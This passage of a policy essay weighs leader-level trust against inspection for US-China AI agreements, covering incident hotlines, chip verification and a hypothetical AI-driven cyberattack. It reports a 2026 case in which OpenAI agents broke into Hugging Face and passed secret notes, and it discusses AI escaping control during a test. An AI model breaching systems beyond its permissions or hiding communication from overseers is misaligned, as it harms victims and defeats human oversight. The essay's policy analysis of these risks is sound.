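| Putting AI on the agenda | Unnecessary | Enough by itself | Unnecessary |
| Authorising officials to talk | Helps a little | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Believing a warning during an incident | Helps in the first hours | Necessary | Necessary before any risky step |
| Limiting military uses | A weak substitute for inspection | Perhaps enough for nuclear launch decisions | Necessary for most other weapons |
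| Restraining the development of dangerous systems | Far too weak alone | Necessary | Necessary |

### Getting officials to talk

Leaders can put AI on the agenda without trusting each other, because discussing a risk commits neither side to anything, but someone has to want the discussion. The lapsed dialogue resumed only after Trump met Xi in Beijing, and Bessent has said Trump directed the new talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

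Finding people to conduct talks is harder than getting leaders to authorise them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that both governments lack the offices needed to write and carry out AI agreements. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, and to exchange good practice without negotiating limits. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body modelled on the talks between American and Chinese officers about encounters at sea. Through it, the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up procedures for warnings and review incidents.

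Analysts disagree about whether the United States and China must trust each other before they can cooperate on AI safety. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, says that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says in the same article that an alert system doesn't need strategic trust first, because it only requires both sides to admit that they share vulnerabilities. Sun seems right about alerts, since the two governments agreed to set up a channel in September while accusing each other of bad faith. Chen's view is more plausible for sensitive subjects such as AI weapons.

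### Limiting military uses

In Lima, Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise may survive without trust or inspection, because keeping it protects a government from its own machines' mistakes even if its rival cheats. Sun wants to build on the promise by bringing in other nuclear powers and agreeing on more detailed red lines, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter post from May 2026. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.

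With most military AI, a country could gain by breaking a limit that its rival keeps. A swarm of drones that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Inspection might not catch a violation, because the drones' owner could install new software the day after an inspector examines them. Trust between the two presidents can't replace inspection, because the officers who choose the software have never met the other country's president.

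### The case for leaders' diplomacy

An AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries, whichever built it, and so could a terrorist who used one to make a biological weapon. Emily Otto of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a contributor to *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), thinks the two governments define safety differently but have common ground on the problem of control. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe travelling to China to make the American case about loss of control and coming back believing there was a basis for structured talks. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents and also found overlap in how the two countries see AI risks.

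The race itself may stem partly from fear. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating, and treats the race as a trust dilemma like Rousseau's stag hunt, with mutual restraint as the best outcome for both sides. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes a similar problem in the same newsletter post: the harder each side seeks security through a technological lead, the less secure both may become. If they are right, it would help a great deal for each leader to understand that the other is racing out of fear.

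Trump and Xi also have unusually wide power over the relationship. Xi heads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, so he is in a much stronger position than Nawaz Sharif was in 1999. Trump has changed American chip policy largely on his own. The aggregation problem is smaller, though still present, when each leader can give orders to most of the people who might object.

The most persuasive argument is that only leaders can overrule agencies whose job is to expect the worst. Harding (2026) reports in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* that, after the Beijing summit, the American delegation had orders to throw away everything its members had received or acquired in China. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the outputs of American ones. Officials still held their AI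 talks less than two weeks later.

Leaders may matter most in getting inspections accepted. Security agencies will object to letting foreigners into a data centre, however good the technical plan is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections blocked arms control agreements during the Cold War. Gorbachev dropped those objections, and a Soviet leader who shared his generals' view of the Americans probably would not have.

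Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, argues that intense competition makes diplomacy more necessary. He sees "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement", even if it starts modestly.

### The case against

American and Chinese leaders may not agree on a policy even if they both see AI as dangerous. Kevin Allison, writing in Lewis and colleagues, thinks Beijing's overriding concern is protecting the Party, so the two sides mean different things by "risk". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Cai worries about the race but says China would not accept rules that the United States had written alone.

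Leaders tried something similar in 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. Elly Rostoum, also in Lewis and colleagues, says that the deal has almost no force left, if it ever had any. She sees little interest on either side in working together on cybersecurity.

The rewards for cheating could be enormous. Suppose a government would gain 1 unit from mutual restraint but lose 100 if it stopped while its rival secretly carried on. Its trust threshold is then 100/101, or about 99 per cent. No number of friendly meetings will make a sensible leader that confident in a rival. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ran a huge secret weapons programme for years afterwards. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* cites that convention as a reason for Washington to keep talking but refuse enforceable limits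 on AI.

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, which makes a leader's promises about those systems harder to keep. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who understand the risks work mostly in companies and universities, while governments hold the power to manage a national crisis. A president could sincerely promise that American companies will delay a dangerous model and then discover that he has no legal power to make them, or that one of them trained it months ago.

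The technology also changes quickly enough to make a limit obsolete. If the computing needed to train a given system halves every year, a system that takes 8,000 chips today will take 1,000 in three years. Inspectors who watch only the largest data centres would then miss it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses the connection between growing computing power and verification.

Personal trust may end even sooner. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the Constitution bars him from another. Xi has no term limit, but he would have to build trust again with a new president, as Gorbachev did with Bush after Reagan.

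These objections are a strong case against relying on trust to restrain AI development, but they give little reason not to use it to start talks. Analysts who call themselves optimists and pessimists often predict much the same outcome. Allison expected at most a working group, a hotline or a framework for future talks, which is roughly what the September summit produced. Xiao, who favours cooperation, calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and wants to begin with narrow risks such as misuse by criminals and terrorists.

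The real disagreement is over slowing the most advanced AI development. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for both governments to discuss this. Peter Salib also wants a deal, but he argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept one that leaves it permanently second. He thinks Washington must be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. Because his plan relies on pressure, warmth between the presidents would do little to help unless it kept the threat from turning into a wider conflict.

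### Missiles and chips

The INF Treaty worked because inspectors could count missiles, identify them and watch the other side destroy them. All three are harder with AI.

AI chips are small and number in the millions, so they are harder to track than missiles, which were large, came from a few factories and belonged only to armed forces. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, about 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them, but it identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. It used public sources, so intelligence agencies presumably know more. They would still have trouble with smuggling, because border guards can detect radioactive material but not chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

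Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell types of missile apart by measuring the neutrons the missiles gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where no instrument can yet establish to every expert's satisfaction that a model is safe. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which might also learn valuable secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this conflict between openness and security explains why arms control is so rare. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes from their work that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

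A pause in AI development would also be easier to reverse than the destruction of missiles. Replacing a crushed missile required a factory, but a laboratory can restart a paused training run the same afternoon, and one person could carry a copy of a finished model out of the building. The treaty's missiles were also a small part of each superpower's nuclear arsenal, so both could give them up and still feel safe. A government that believes AI will decide who dominates the century won't see a limit on its best systems as a small sacrifice.

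Mauricio Baker studied nuclear verification in 2023 and judged that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed before. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), his argument depends on focusing on physical things such as chips and developing the methods before they are needed.

### Which promises could inspectors check today?

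Inspectors have two jobs, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They have to confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country has no large computing facilities it hasn't declared. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to do this. Three use hardware:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
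- sensors that measure things like power use

The other three methods use people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. A determined government could probably evade the hardware methods until engineers improve them substantially. The methods that use people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know the secret. Suppose each person in a hidden project has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is

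1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

With 20 people, the chance that someone comes forward is only about 10 per cent. For a large project, the chance could be much lower than estimated, because colleagues influence one another and frightened employees may all stay silent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful, because states would probably sign such a strict agreement only when many people were already worried about AI, and worried people are more likely to come forward.

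Inspectors who interview employees can be fooled by liars, as people were in lie-detection experiments. But unlike a president at a summit, inspectors can question dozens of employees separately and check their answers for contradictions, which doesn't require judging anyone's face.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that visits to data centres can often replace verification tools that don't exist yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests protecting trade secrets by letting inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. It also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency got its model agreement on inspections thirteen years after its founding, a long time given how quickly AI is developing.

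Hidden facilities are the hardest part of verifying an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that finding them becomes intractable as the size limit falls, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide computing under the sea, though it is unclear whether anyone could build such a site at the scale the largest models require. Limits on research would need still more verification, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods.

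On present evidence, American and Chinese promises would differ a great deal in how easily the other side could check them:

| Promise | Could the other side check it now? |
|---|---|
| Hold talks and name contact points | Yes, by attending and calling |
| Allow an agreed sale of chips | Mostly, because buyers know whether the chips arrive |
| Test models before releasing them | Partly, for public models whose developers share the results |
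| Report serious incidents | Only if the incident comes to light some other way |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear launches | No |
| Stay below a limit on training | Partly, at large known sites that admit inspectors |

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chip sales the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity. But delivering chips shows only that a government is sincere about trade. Testing AI systems before release may be a better place to begin. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Rules about release would not cover models that companies keep for themselves, which may be the most dangerous.

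### A call about a cyberattack

Suppose an AI-driven attack shuts down payment systems in several Chinese cities, and Chinese investigators trace it to an American laboratory. The American president calls Xi and tells him that the AI escaped during a test and that nobody authorised the attack.

Two companies went through something like this in July 2026. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cyber Daily reported that Hugging Face still didn't know which model was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). Xiao notes that an open Chinese model helped contain the agents. The twelve days of uncertainty did no great harm because both were American companies without military forces. Xiao worries that a government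 in the same position could mistake a malfunction for an act of war.

If the two leaders know each other, Xi might be more willing to take the call. He could also compare the president's manner with how the president usually talks, as Dobrynin did with Robert Kennedy. But knowing each other doesn't guarantee that either leader will answer. In 1999, American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was an accident. Bill Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, had exchanged state visits in the previous two years, yet calls on the hotline between their capitals went unanswered, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Calls also went unanswered after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided in 2001.

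Suppose Xi does answer, and initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the attack was unauthorised. A president who had ordered it would also deny it, so the denial alone shouldn't change Xi's mind. If the president sounds honest, and Xi judges honesty as well as people in lie-detection experiments do, Xi's estimate rises to 54 per cent.

Whether a 54 per cent chance that the attack was unauthorised is enough depends on the response Xi is considering. He could delay retaliation for a few hours while keeping his defences up. Suppose this gains 4 units if the attack was unauthorised, by avoiding a needless conflict, and loses 1 if it was deliberate. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance that the attack was unauthorised is above only 20 per cent, so Xi should wait even without a call. A call from someone he knows may still make waiting easier, because it gives him something to tell generals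 who want to strike back at once.

Xi could also cancel the military alert and reconnect the payment systems. Suppose this also gains 4 units if the president is right, but loses 36 if a second attack follows. Xi then needs to be 90 per cent confident that the president is right. If he goes ahead with 54 per cent confidence, he loses about 14 units on average.

Technical evidence could help Xi judge whether an incident was an accident. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face worked out what the agents had done by analysing more than 17,000 recorded events. If the American laboratory handed over records that were twelve times as likely after an accident as after a planned attack, Xi's confidence that the incident was an accident would rise from 50 per cent to about 92 per cent, or to 93 per cent if the president also sounded honest. But the records would come from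 the country under suspicion, so Chinese investigators would have to compare them with records from their own networks before giving them that much weight.

The president's reassurance could be false even if he isn't lying. An American agency might have launched the attack without telling him. Or he might be right that nobody ordered it but wrong that the laboratory has stopped it. OpenAI traced the origins of the Hugging Face breach to 7 May, two months before the intrusion, and a president who had to call within an hour would know very little about the events leading up to such an attack. In both cases Xi could correctly judge that the president was sincere and still reconnect the payment systems just before a second attack. Knowing and liking the president would make Xi more likely to make this mistake. Afterwards he would have good reason to disbelieve the next warning, even if it was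 true.

The calls therefore need engineers as well as presidents on both ends. The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries is a poor choice because a call requires 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh recommend a separate channel that civilian agencies would run and use regularly, so that it still works in an emergency. It would carry only technical facts, so Xi would still have to ask the president who was to blame.
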